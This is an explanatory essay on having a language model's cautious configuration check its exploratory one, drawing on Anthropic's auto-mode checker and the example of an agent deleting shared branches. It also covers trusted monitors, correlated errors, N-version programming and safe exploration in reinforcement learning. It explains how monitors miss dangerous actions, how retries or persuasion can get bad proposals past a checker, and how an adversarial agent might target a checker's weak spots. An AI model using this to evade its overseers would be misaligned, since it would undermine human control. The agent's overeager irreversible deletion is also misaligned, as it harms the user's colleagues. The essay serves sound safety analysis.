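# Using a model's own conservative mode to oversee its exploratory mode

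## What it means for one configuration of a model to check another

Developers of AI systems often have a model propose an answer or action, then use the same model under more cautious settings to decide whether to approve it. This arrangement appears in both mathematics contests and commercial coding tools, and it has no settled name.

A case from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, includes every part of such a check. A user asks the agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel lines of work on the same software, some stored on the user's own machine and others on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the branches on the server, writes a pattern that matches the old-looking ones, and issues a command to delete them. Before the command runs, a second model call reads the request and the command and must allow or block the deletion. In Anthropic's *How we built Claude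 Code auto mode*, which adapts the case from an internal incident log, the second call is meant to block the deletion because the request was vague, the deletion is irreversible, and the user may have meant only the branches on their own machine.

A *configuration* is a model together with its instructions, its context (the text in front of it), its sampling settings, its reasoning budget and any fine-tuning. The agent, which makes the proposals, runs in an *exploratory mode* that developers tune or instruct to get the task done. The reviewing call runs in a *conservative mode*, tuned or instructed to reject when in doubt. *Checker* is a broader term for anything that accepts, rejects or scores a proposal, whether or not it is the same model as the proposer. The term is useful even in this case because the reviewing call runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the user may have picked a different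 Claude model for the agent.

### What can differ and what stays shared

New settings can make a checker stricter or laxer overall, and they can change which bad proposals it can recognise. Strictness is easy to change, but recognition is much harder. If the checker has the same blind spots as the proposer, being strict about everything else helps little.

Changing the temperature, the setting for how much randomness enters the choice of each next word, does the least to make two configurations' errors independent. Coburn, Sanner and Silver (2026), in *Social Chain of Thought*, built panels of simulated medical specialists on a single model, with "innovative" specialists at a temperature of 0.7 and "conservative" ones at 0.3. On a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match, the correlation between two agents' errors across cases was 0.690 when they had the same persona and temperature.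 It was 0.677 when their temperatures differed, a change well within the margin of error. *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) found that a tendency to see links between unrelated events persisted at temperatures of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026) found that when models estimated the views of different groups of people, a higher temperature changed their error only modestly, while mixing models of different families improved the estimates more steadily. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, explains that knowledge is fixed within one model, so each question has the same chance of a correct answer on every pass. Sampling again can expose an unstable answer, but it can't supply a fact the model never learned.

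New instructions lower the correlation slightly more. Giving two of the medical agents different personas at the same temperature brought it down to 0.648. *Model Capability Dominates* (Nitarach, 2026) reports a comparable test on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, using a system that draws eight attempts from one model and takes a vote. The standard setup averaged 39.3 correct over 21 runs. Other temperatures gave 37 to 40, mixtures of four problem-solving prompts gave 38 to 40, and a smaller model under the same conditions gave 31.0. Since repeat runs of the standard setup varied by about 1.7 points, most of the prompt and temperature effects could be noise. These scores also don't measure how much the errors overlap. Nitarach does report a negative correlation between attempts at the same problem, but that figure carries no information because the formula behind it returns −1/(*N*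 − 1) for *N* attempts on any problem with mixed votes.

A small change in instructions can have a large effect on a checker's strictness. Anthropic's checker makes two passes over the same text. The first is told to "err on the side of blocking" and gives a verdict without reasoning. It wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and let through 6.6% of dangerous ones. The second pass reasons carefully, but only about actions the first flagged, so it cannot catch a danger the first missed. With both passes, wrongful blocks fell to 0.4%, while the share of dangerous actions let through rose to 17%.

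Giving a checker a larger reasoning budget has mixed effects. On questions of fact, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found in *The Future of Facts* that more reasoning left overall accuracy roughly unchanged but changed the mix of errors, with OpenAI's models accepting more true statements and more false ones. The budget seems to matter more for checking agents' work. In OpenAI's *monitoring monitorability*, a weak model watching a strong agent did better with more reasoning, and gained more from it when it could also read the agent's reasoning. This is probably because thinking longer helps a checker work out what a command will do but does little to recover a missing fact.

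The same model can reach a different verdict when its context changes. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) compares presenting the same work to the checker as an unlabelled proposal, as something the model has just written in the same response, and as the model's own output from an earlier turn. Anthropic found that its checker did worse on a test set of overeager actions when it also read the agent's messages and tool results.

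Of the ways to configure a model, fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, changes it most deeply, though unevenly. Hermes 3.1 and Llama 3.1-70B started from the same base weights but had different later training. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (2026), their preferences over 15 outcomes correlated at 0.05, while those of Llama and the unrelated DeepSeek correlated at 0.60. (Hermes gave a usable answer to only 37.1% of calls, so some of that gap is noise.) Errors of knowledge seem harder to change. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models that both miss a multiple-choice question choose the same wrong option. Random choice among three wrong options would give a third. The average pair on one leaderboard of 71 models reached 60%, and a Llama vision model and its text-only relative reached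 97%. So a developer can probably train different values or better checking habits into a checker more easily than different knowledge. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes an attempt to train such habits, in which one model learned to write proofs, find the faults in them and repair those faults before answering.

### Five designs

The simplest design, *agreement among samples*, has no separate judge. The model answers the same question several times, and a program compares only the final answers, not the reasoning behind them. Under *self-consistency*, the program returns the most common answer. A more cautious program uses *abstention*, returning nothing when the answers vary widely. Nitarach's system stops early once four of its eight attempts agree.

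In *self-verification*, the model receives a question and its own answer, and judges whether the answer is correct. In *self-critique*, the model lists the answer's faults and then revises it. After a rejection, the model usually tries again. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) allowed up to ten attempts and kept the last one if the checker had accepted none.

In *guarded sampling*, a bold configuration draws an output, and the system compares the output's probability under that configuration with its probability under a cautious one. Neither configuration gives a verdict in words. The cautious configuration is often a *reference policy*, an existing way of acting that its users consider safe. If the output is far more probable under the bold configuration than under the cautious one, the system draws again or abstains.

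The deletion of the branches is a case of *approval before execution*. The agent proposes a command, and the checker receives the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the checker to approve a command. When the checker blocks a command, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops and escalates to a human.

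A *trusted monitor* is a defence against an agent that deliberately works against its users, rather than one that makes mistakes. It is often a smaller or older model that developers believe is unlikely to do the same. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) describes monitors that read an agent's actions, its written reasoning or both, and an alarm can block the action or bring in a human. Many monitors now in use are not weaker models. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that one frontier agent typically monitors another, so the two may share the errors that a trusted monitor is supposed to avoid.

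### Counting a checker's mistakes

The *miss rate* is the share of bad proposals that a checker accepts. The *false alarm rate* is the share of good proposals that it rejects. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 proposals, of which 100 are bad, and compare an ordinary checker with two that never look:

| Checker | Bad, accepted | Bad, rejected | Good, accepted | Good, rejected | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
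|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15 | 85 | 855 | 45 | 15% | 5% |
| Rejects everything | 0 | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0% | 100% |
| Accepts everything | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0 | 100% | 0% |

A checker that rejects every proposal has a perfect miss rate, because no bad proposal gets through, but it also prevents the agent from doing anything. A miss rate is therefore uninformative without the false alarm rate. Overall accuracy can mislead as well. Because 90% of the proposals here are good, a checker that accepts everything is right 90% of the time, compared with 94% for the ordinary checker. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of the better do-nothing strategy, either accepting everything or rejecting everything, which leaves the ordinary checker with 4 points. Even this small margin reflects a large drop in the share of bad proposals, from 10% before the check to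 1.7% of those accepted (15 of 870).

The literature uses conflicting names for these rates, so a miss may be called a false negative or a false positive. Anthropic treats the checker as a detector of danger and calls an accepted bad action a false negative. Lu and colleagues treat it as a verifier of answers and call an accepted wrong answer a false positive.

### Why developers use the same model anyway

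One practical advantage of using the same model as the checker is that a developer who already runs it doesn't need to train or host another. Calls that read the same text can also share most of the computation, as the two passes of Anthropic's checker do. The checker also has the same knowledge as the proposer, whereas a smaller model may not process a subtle piece of code well enough to detect its errors.

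Checking an answer can also be easier than producing one. Davidson and colleagues describe three forms of this *generation-verification gap*: computational, factual and aesthetic. Solving a sudoku can take a long search, but checking a finished grid is quick. Recognising a name in a list is easier than recalling it. A model can also prefer better writing than it can produce. The factual gap can be wide. GPT 5.4 was right half the time when asked for the final scores of professional basketball games from around 2013. When it was shown scores instead, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the altered ones. The same researchers also trained smaller models on invented facts, and the models learned to verify each fact before they could produce it. *Theoretical Modeling of Large Language Model Self-Improvement Training Dynamics Through Solver-Verifier Gap* (2025) reports similar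 experimental results for a model choosing among several candidate answers.

This advantage has limits. When Davidson and colleagues trained models on a changed fact, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one too, so a checker of this kind would approve outdated answers. Mathematical proofs also lack the quick check that a sudoku has. On *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 rejected 21.1% of valid proofs and accepted 26.7% of invalid ones. Lu and colleagues found that checking an answer to a knowledge question takes essentially the same knowledge as answering it, and that models gained little on any task from checking their own answers.

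That seems to conflict with the basketball result, but the tests differ. Davidson and colleagues mostly supplied the wrong answers from outside, while Lu and colleagues also had models judge wrong answers the models had produced. A model may well accept a wrong score it produced itself, even if it would reject one from another source.

The main worry about this arrangement is that the checker may be wrong in the same places as the proposer. The blogger henryaj, in *You've got it*, contrasts it with safety devices in aircraft. A terrain radar is a different system from the pilot and checks for one specific thing, whereas two Claudes are "the same kind of mind reviewing the same work". The contrast is a little unfair to the checker in the branches case, which reads less than the agent does and answers a narrower question. But the checker has no knowledge that the agent lacks. If the model takes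 "clean up" to cover the shared server, both configurations start from that reading, and only the instruction to be strict can lead the checker to object.

Errors are *correlated* when two configurations fail on the same cases more often than their separate error rates would predict. A checker whose errors are correlated with the proposer's can miss far more of the proposer's mistakes than its average miss rate suggests. Lu and colleagues found that the more a checker's own solutions resembled the solver's, the more wrong answers it accepted. Using a checker from another developer only partly solves this problem. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that different models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable.

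### What the evidence can establish

Many monitoring techniques are new, and AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) describes their efficacy and limits as poorly understood. Nitarach bases voting among samples on the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows that a majority becomes almost certain to be right as voters are added, if each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent. Only measurement can show whether eight samples from one model are anywhere near independent.

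Controlled experiments can measure how well a checker works, because the experimenter knows the right answers and can hold a proposal fixed while changing one thing about the checker. Their drawback is that the test material is artificial. Anthropic's full pipeline missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, but 17% of 52 dangerous actions from real sessions. The two sets contain different kinds of action, so artificiality may not explain the whole difference. Still, the synthetic figure alone would have suggested a much better checker.

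Records of deployed systems contain mistakes that agents actually make, but often only a few. Seventeen per cent of 52 is about nine actions, and a standard 95% interval around that percentage runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The records also contain only what somebody noticed. Anthropic's 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. AISI similarly treats the output of its monitor for cheating in evaluations as a lower bound, because the monitor may have missed some cases. These records are likely to undercount shared errors in particular, because an error that the agent, the checker and the human reader all overlook is never logged.

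## The arithmetic of shared errors

A mistake gets past a check when the exploratory mode makes a bad proposal and the conservative mode accepts it. The share of all proposals that end this way is the *released error rate*:

released error rate = P(bad) × P(accepted, given bad)

The second factor is the checker's miss rate, which must be measured on this proposer's own errors. Suppose 10% of an agent's proposals are bad, and its developer has correctly measured the checker's miss rate as 10% on a broad collection of mistakes from other sources. Multiplying the two gives a released error rate of 1%. Now suppose the checker shares 60% of the agent's errors and always accepts those, while still missing 10% of the rest. Its miss rate on the agent's errors is 60% plus a tenth of the remaining 40%, or 64%, so the released error rate is 6.4%.

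Making the checker stricter would barely help here, because even if it caught every error it didn't share with the agent, the released error rate would still be 6%. Improving the agent can help just as little. If further training removed all the errors that the checker doesn't share, bad proposals would fall from 10% to 6%, but the checker would accept all that remained. The released error rate would fall only from 6.4% to 6%, because the checker was already catching most of the errors that training removed.

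### Why independent programs fail together

Engineers met this problem long before language models, in software for aircraft and nuclear plants. In *N-version programming*, several teams separately write a program from the same specification, the programs run side by side, and a voter takes the majority output. Its advocates hoped that the programs would fail independently, so that two programs that each fail on one input in a thousand would fail together on one in a million.

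Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed why that multiplication goes wrong even if the teams never speak to each other. Some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(*x*) be the share of all the programs teams might write that would fail on input *x*. If we pick two programs independently and give both the input *x*, both fail with probability θ(*x*)². The overall chance of a joint failure is the average of θ² over the inputs the system will meet, written E[θ²]. Since the variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average,

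P(both fail) = E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ)

If the two programs failed independently, they would both fail with probability E[θ]². The variance of θ is never negative, so joint failures are at least this common, and they are exactly this common only if every input is equally hard. When some inputs are harder than others, one program's failure is evidence that the input is hard, which makes the other program more likely to fail too.

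Three cases with the same average failure rate show how much the spread of difficulty matters:

| Chance of failure | Average failure rate | Both fail, if independent | Both fail, by the model | Second fails, given that the first did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% on every input | 5% | 0.25% | 0.25% | 5% |
| 50% on a tenth of inputs, 0% elsewhere | 5% | 0.25% | 2.5% | 50% |
| 100% on a twentieth of inputs, 0% elsewhere | 5% | 0.25% | 5% | 100% |

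The same formula applies to repeated samples from one language model if, as Ali says, the chance of a correct answer to a given question is the same for every sample. A question about a fact the model never learned belongs in the bottom row.

Assuming that programs fail independently can underestimate how many are needed for a given reliability, even when hard inputs are rare and only moderately hard. Eckhardt and Lee worked through a case in which about 99% of inputs cause no failures, and no input causes more than a tenth of the programs to fail. On average, a program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would bring the failure rate below one in a billion, but under their model this takes seventeen programs.

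### Different as well as stricter

Eckhardt and Lee draw both programs from the same pool. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let the pools differ, as when a manager makes two teams use different programming languages or test methods. Each pool then has its own difficulty function:

P(both fail) = E[θ_A] × E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

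The covariance is positive when inputs that are hard for A tend to be hard for B, and negative when they tend to be easy for B. If the two functions are identical, the covariance equals the variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. If it is negative, A and B fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose A fails half the time on one tenth of inputs, B fails half the time on a different tenth, and neither fails elsewhere. If their failures were independent, they would both fail on 0.25% of inputs, but in fact they never fail together.

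Let θ_A(*x*) be the chance that the exploratory mode makes a bad proposal on input *x*, and θ_B(*x*) the chance that the conservative mode accepts a bad proposal there. The released error rate is the chance that both fail. Because the two modes share a model, their hard inputs probably overlap a great deal. Suppose the exploratory mode is wrong half the time on a tenth of inputs, and the conservative mode would accept half of the bad proposals on that same tenth. Then 2.5% of all proposals are released errors. A stricter instruction that halves the conservative mode's misses lowers this to 1.25%. This helps, but the rate is still ten times what it would be if the two modes failed independently, because halving the misses halves the independent rate too. The developer could instead reach 1.25% by changing the conservative mode so that half of its hard inputs lie where the exploratory mode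 makes no mistakes. Unlike added strictness, which usually causes more false alarms, this change need not do so.

Littlewood, Popov and Strigini point out in *Modelling software design diversity* (2001) that a second version can be very different from the first and still so unreliable that a pair of ordinary versions would do better, so difference alone is a poor guide. They also see no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Littlewood and Miller found one in data from an experiment with planted errors, but the 2001 review calls that case rather contrived.

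Even identical copies of software can help if they run under different conditions. Littlewood and colleagues cite records from Tandem computers, which ran two copies of the same software slightly out of step. These systems survived 82% of the failures that software caused, since many bugs appeared only when a machine was in a particular state. Ammann and Knight reran programs that had failed on one input with a slightly altered input, and the chance of a second failure ranged from 0 to 99% depending on the fault. Rephrasing a question for the checker, or giving it a fresh context (a new conversation without the exchange that produced the proposal), also changes the conditions, so it should help with errors that depend on wording or earlier text.

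### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Knight and Leveson (1986) tested independence directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program read simulated radar echoes and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment, with a different set for each program so that the tests would not filter out the same faults everywhere. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared each program's 241 results per input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

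Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on slightly under 1% of inputs. But at least two programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If failures were independent, their separate failure rates would predict about 126 such inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of these failures came from shared misconceptions. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles when they should have compared the angles, which makes no difference in exact arithmetic but does at limited precision. More than one programmer forgot one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. That omission made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so using programmers from different universities did not prevent shared faults.

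Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading proponent of N-version programming, sharply criticized the experiment, as did his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They objected that the programs were small classroom exercises, that nobody had imposed a development method, and that the testing was inadequate. Avizienis conjectured that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. The critics also cited a UCLA study of six programs that found very few identical faults.

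Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA study had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent. Programs with quite different faults can fail on the same input, and in their own experiment some failed together because of faults in unrelated parts of the code. They also noted that their programs failed less often than those in the earlier UCLA experiments that reported failure rates. The 64-page UCLA specification had prescribed many of the algorithms, which left less room for the programs to differ.

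Joseph had also argued that a voting system produces a wrong result only if a majority of its versions make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that by this standard a program could become arbitrarily reliable by aborting every time. They are surely right about a flight controller, but a system that answers questions can often return nothing without serious harm, so dissimilar errors do less damage there.

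The best evidence in the dispute is a replication by a NASA-led group that included Kelly. The group collected the same type of data from 20 programs written at four universities and also rejected independence. Neither experiment shows what would happen with large programs written by professional teams, and Knight and Leveson say their result is conditional on the application. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming*, a later study by Cai, Lyu and Vouk, one of whom was among the critics, still described fault correlation as debatable.

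Diversity improved average reliability in the experiment, though readers have often taken the result as proof that diversity is useless. Knight and Leveson's reply gives an average failure rate of 0.0007 for single programs and 0.00004 for majority votes among three, about a 17-fold improvement. Given the programs' individual failure rates, the improvement would have been roughly 600-fold if they had failed independently. The reported failure rates are averages, and Littlewood and colleagues note that some of the three-program systems were considerably less reliable than some single programs.

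The question has become practical again because language models make it easy to produce extra versions of a program, as *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) observes. If one model writes all the versions from the same prompt, they come from a single pool, and Eckhardt and Lee's formula applies with its full variance term.

### What twenty votes are worth

Condorcet's jury theorem assumes that voters' errors are independent, and *Jury theorems* calls the familiar form of the theorem "naive". When errors are not independent, a vote loses accuracy by an amount that depends on the correlation between voters.

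Let each of *n* voters be right with probability *p*, and let ρ be the correlation between any two of them being right. If the voters are independent, the share of correct votes has variance *p*(1−*p*)/*n*. Correlation adds a covariance term for every pair of voters, which raises the variance to

*p*(1−*p*) × [1 + (*n*−1)ρ] / *n*

This is the variance that a smaller number of independent votes would have. As *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it, that *effective number of votes* is

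*n* / [1 + (*n*−1)ρ]

Twenty votes with ρ = 0.3 are worth 20/6.7, or about three, independent votes. Adding voters soon stops helping because the variance never falls below ρ*p*(1−*p*), a limit that *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) contrasts with Condorcet's result. At ρ = 0.3, even a million votes are worth about 3.3. Correlations of this size occur among language models. *SynthAVE* (2026) estimates 2.6 effective votes from 21 judge configurations, and *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports two from nine judges.

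*How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) cautions that the formula for effective votes describes the averaging of errors. A majority vote worth "three effective votes" can therefore be much more or less accurate than a majority of three independent voters. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time, with a correlation of 0.375 between samples, twenty samples are worth about two and a half votes. If the model has a 90% chance of being right on half the questions and a 30% chance on the other half, a very large vote gets the easier half right and the harder half wrong. It scores 50%, worse than a single sample. If the model instead has a 75% chance on four-fifths of the questions and no chance on the rest, a very large vote scores 80%. The average accuracy and the correlation are the same in both cases.

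Eckhardt and Lee found the corresponding effect in software. On any input where most programs fail, adding programs makes a wrong majority more likely. In one of their examples, the failure rate was lowest with seven programs and rose with each one added after that.

A developer who runs several cautious checks on each proposal can require one, most or all of them to accept it. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) models this choice and finds that positive correlation leaves an error that a larger committee cannot remove. Such correlation can also change the best number of acceptances to require, which depends on how harmful a false acceptance is compared with a false rejection. Requiring unanimity works well when each check misses a bad proposal only some of the time. For example, if five checks each have a 50% chance of accepting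 a particular bad proposal, independently of one another, all five accept it about 3% of the time. Requiring unanimity does not help if every check is certain to accept the proposal.

### A simple channel that might be perfect

Engineers can, however, multiply probabilities in one arrangement. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) starts from the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear plant, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The main channel runs about 100,000 lines of code, so engineers could plausibly claim that it seldom fails, but not that it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler, so its engineers might argue that it has no design faults and will never fail because of one.

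Let *p*_A be the probability that the complex channel fails when the reactor needs it, and *p*_B the probability that the simple channel is *not* perfect. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby assume the worst case, in which an imperfect simple channel fails every time the complex one does. Even then, the probability of system failure is at most *p*_A × *p*_B. The two probabilities can be multiplied because whether the simple channel is perfect doesn't depend on the input. A failure of the complex channel suggests that the input was hard, but a perfect channel has no hard inputs, so the failure doesn't change the probability that the simple channel is perfect.

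That argument treats both probabilities as known. In practice, assessors have to estimate them, and a misunderstanding of the system's requirements could undermine both channels at once. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term *C* for causes common to both. With illustrative values of 10⁻⁵ for *C*, 10⁻³ for *p*_A and 10⁻² for *p*_B, the bound comes to about 2 × 10⁻⁵, half of it from the common causes.

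Littlewood and Rushby illustrate such a cause with an Airbus A340 that lost two engines over Europe in 2005 because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the pumps, and the system had put the "healthiest" one in charge, but a fault prevented that computer from sending its commands. A separate device monitored the fuel levels, but the warning system ignored its alarm because it was designed to use that alarm only if both control computers had failed. The monitor worked, but a wrong criterion for a healthy computer made it useless. Littlewood and Rushby recommend that monitors check properties directly related to safety, such as how much fuel each tank holds, because a component can meet its own specification while the aircraft is in danger.

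A language model in cautious mode does not meet the condition of possible perfection. It is usually the same model as the one it checks, so it is just as complex, and a single observed miss rules out perfection. Anthropic's checker has already missed some dangerous actions, so its *p*_B is 1 and the bound becomes *p*_A, the failure rate with no checker. The checker may still help a great deal, but a developer can establish how much only by measuring how often the model and checker fail together. A low average miss rate is not enough to replace perfection in the bound, because the checker may miss more often on hard inputs.

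A small fixed program could come much closer. In the case of the old branches, a rule that refused every command to delete a branch from the shared server would have stopped the agent, however the model had read the words "clean up". An engineer could check such a rule exhaustively, or nearly so. But it would also block deletions the user wanted, and it would guard only against the danger its author had foreseen. In Littlewood and Rushby's analysis, false alarms count as a separate harm, and a badly chosen rule belongs in *C*.

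### Shared errors and empty verdicts

A checker can also fail because its verdicts carry no information, and the released error rate alone cannot distinguish this from shared errors. Return to the agent with 10% bad proposals, and compare two checkers that each accept 64% of them:

| Checker | Accepts, of bad | Accepts, of good | Released errors, of all proposals | Bad share of accepted proposals |
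|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares many of the agent's errors | 64% | 95% | 6.4% | 7.0% |
| Accepts good and bad alike | 64% | 64% | 6.4% | 10% |

The checker with shared errors is weak, but its approval is still some evidence that the work is good. The other checker does no better than choosing at random. It discards a third of the good work and leaves the proportion of bad work unchanged. A checker is uninformative when its miss rate and false alarm rate add up to 100%, as they do for the checkers in the previous section that accept or reject everything.

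The two problems also need different fixes. A developer can reduce shared errors by giving the checker information or training that the proposer lacks. An uninformative checker first needs some ability to tell good proposals from bad ones, because a stricter threshold would only make it reject more of both.

A checker that shares *all* of the proposer's errors accepts everything the proposer offers, so its miss rate is 100% and its false alarm rate is zero. A checker that approves everything without examining it has the same rates, so testing on the proposer's work alone can't distinguish the two. Testing on bad proposals from another source can, because the checker with shared errors will reject many of them. A developer therefore needs to test on the proposer's own errors to find the released error rate, and on outside errors to find out why it is high.

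Correlation figures can mislead in a similar way, because two accurate checkers will often agree simply because both are right. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) therefore computes the correlation between repeated judgments separately for correct and incorrect items. Pooling the items made the judgments of two models that reason by default look much more correlated than those of the other models, but the difference disappeared when the items were separated.

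### From the models to a real checker

These formulas treat the proposer and the checker as independent draws once the input is fixed. That assumption fails when the checker reads the proposal. A persuasive explanation or a plausible-looking line of code can make it accept an answer it would not have produced, and hiding the agent's explanations removes only part of that influence. Seeing a finished answer can also help the checker notice a flaw. θ_B therefore depends on both the proposal and the question, so a developer cannot calculate it from how often the model answers the question correctly.

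The models also assume that inputs arrive at random from a fixed distribution, which is reasonable for ordinary mistakes. But an agent working against its users would look for the checker's weaknesses, so an average over random inputs would be a poor measure of the danger. Even an honest agent violates the assumption when it retries after a rejection. If a checker misses 10% of bad proposals, independently each time, an agent that keeps making bad proposals gets one accepted within three attempts 27% of the time. If misses depend only on the input, retrying matters less, because the checker either accepts the first attempt or rejects them all.

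None of these formulas gives the value of θ for an actual model. Littlewood and colleagues consider θ practically impossible to estimate for a conventional program, because that would take many independently written versions. It is easier to estimate for a language model, because a developer can sample the model a hundred times on the same question and count the failures. But this works only for questions with known answers. It also measures variation within only one model, so a developer would have to measure separately how much its hard questions overlap with another model's.

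Showing that a checker is very reliable also takes a lot of testing. Littlewood and colleagues calculate that 99% confidence in a failure rate no worse than one in a thousand takes about 4,600 trials without a failure. To support that claim about its miss rate, a checker would have to catch about 4,600 bad proposals from the agent it oversees without missing one. For comparison, Anthropic's set of dangerous actions from real sessions had 52 examples.

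## Sampling methods in which a cautious distribution limits a bolder one

A developer who cannot establish a checker's miss rate can still limit how far the exploratory mode departs from cautious behavior. Guarded sampling sets this limit through calculations on rewards, penalties or probabilities. Much of the math comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. Each method has a theorem that bounds the harm, and each theorem depends heavily on one or two assumptions about the cautious behavior.

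### Earning room to explore

A company may have a strategy that works acceptably and a learning program that could find a better one. The program has to try new actions to learn, and some will turn out badly. *Conservative exploration* permits this as long as the program's total reward stays close to what the existing strategy, the *baseline*, would have earned. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, start from the simplest case, in which an action earns a reward but doesn't change the situation that follows. If *r*(*a*_i) is the expected reward of the action at step *i*, and *r*(*a*_b) that of the baseline action, then at every step *t* the program must satisfy

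*r*(*a*₁) + … + *r*(*a*_t) ≥ (1−α) × *t* × *r*(*a*_b)

where α is the share of the baseline's reward that the developer is willing to risk.

At each step, a learning algorithm proposes an action, and the program checks whether the inequality would still hold if that action earned the lowest reward consistent with the evidence. If it would not, the program takes the baseline action instead. Each baseline step adds *r*(*a*_b) to the left side and only (1−α)*r*(*a*_b) to the right, which leaves a surplus that allows exploration later. With a baseline reward of 1 and α = 0.1, nine baseline steps allow one new action that earns nothing, because the total reward is then 9 and the requirement after ten steps is also 9.

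When actions change the situation, playing the baseline may build no surplus. A program that has let a warehouse run empty can't go back to the baseline and immediately earn what the baseline would have earned with full shelves. Garcelon and colleagues therefore compare a pessimistic estimate of the program's expected reward with what the baseline would have earned had it run from the beginning. In a simulated inventory problem with 70,000 steps, averaged over 100 runs, the conservative learner met the condition at every value of α they tried, while the same learner without the check broke it repeatedly in the first 15,000 steps. The check slows learning. In their bound, the time spent on the baseline can grow with the square root of the total time, whereas in the simplest case it stays constant.

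Garcelon and colleagues' theorem depends on the program being able to recover from mistakes. They assume that any *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, eventually gets from any state to any other, so nothing the program does is permanent. Deleting a colleague's only copy of some work violates that assumption. Tasks that restart from the same point after each attempt are easier, and a coding agent working in a disposable copy of a system comes close to this. The condition also applies to totals, so it allows a program with a large surplus to use it all up on one very bad action.

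Daoudi, Formoso and colleagues (2023), in *Conservative Exploration for Policy Optimization via Off-Policy Policy Evaluation*, apply the same rule without building a model of the environment. To predict how a new policy would do, they reuse records of earlier attempts and give more weight to those that the new policy would have been likely to produce. They have to assume that the policies are not too different, because the method doesn't work otherwise. If the exploratory mode produces something radically new, few of the records will help predict how it would do.

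### Falling back before the budget runs out

Conservative exploration counts harm as lost reward, so a profitable action can make up for a dangerous one. Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, keep the two apart. Their algorithm, SOOPER, gives harm its own measure, called cost, and a budget *d* for each attempt at the task. The developer supplies a conservative policy, which might come from old data or a simulator. Before each action, SOOPER tests whether

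cost so far + pessimistic estimate of future cost < *d*

The estimate assumes that the robot takes the proposed action now and follows the conservative policy from then on. If the sum is below the budget, the robot takes the action. Otherwise the conservative policy takes over. The robot can therefore take a bold step only if it could still return to the conservative policy without exceeding the budget.

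The pessimism comes from an ensemble of neural networks that each predict how the environment will respond. SOOPER adds their disagreement to the estimated cost, so the estimate is higher in unfamiliar territory and the robot switches to the conservative policy early there. As data accumulate, the disagreement shrinks and the robot can explore further. The exploratory policy trains in a simulation built from the same networks, where an attempt ends as soon as the fallback would take over. The attempt's final reward is a low estimate of what the conservative policy would have earned from that point, so the exploratory policy learns to avoid triggering the fallback whenever a safe and more rewarding route exists.

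Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within budget in every episode of training. It stayed within budget throughout in five simulated tasks where the conservative policy had trained under slightly wrong physics. They also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car that received 60 commands a second and had to reach a goal behind three tires. Across five training runs, the car met the safety constraint and ended with about twice the conservative policy's reward.

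The proof requires a conservative policy that stays within the budget in every environment the developer considers possible. It also requires uncertainty estimates wide enough to contain the truth, which is harder to defend. Wendl and colleagues found that disagreement among an ensemble of networks was a reliable measure of uncertainty in their experiments. But if all the networks make the same wrong prediction, they don't disagree, so the penalty added for uncertainty disappears even though the prediction is wrong.

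### Capping the probability of each output

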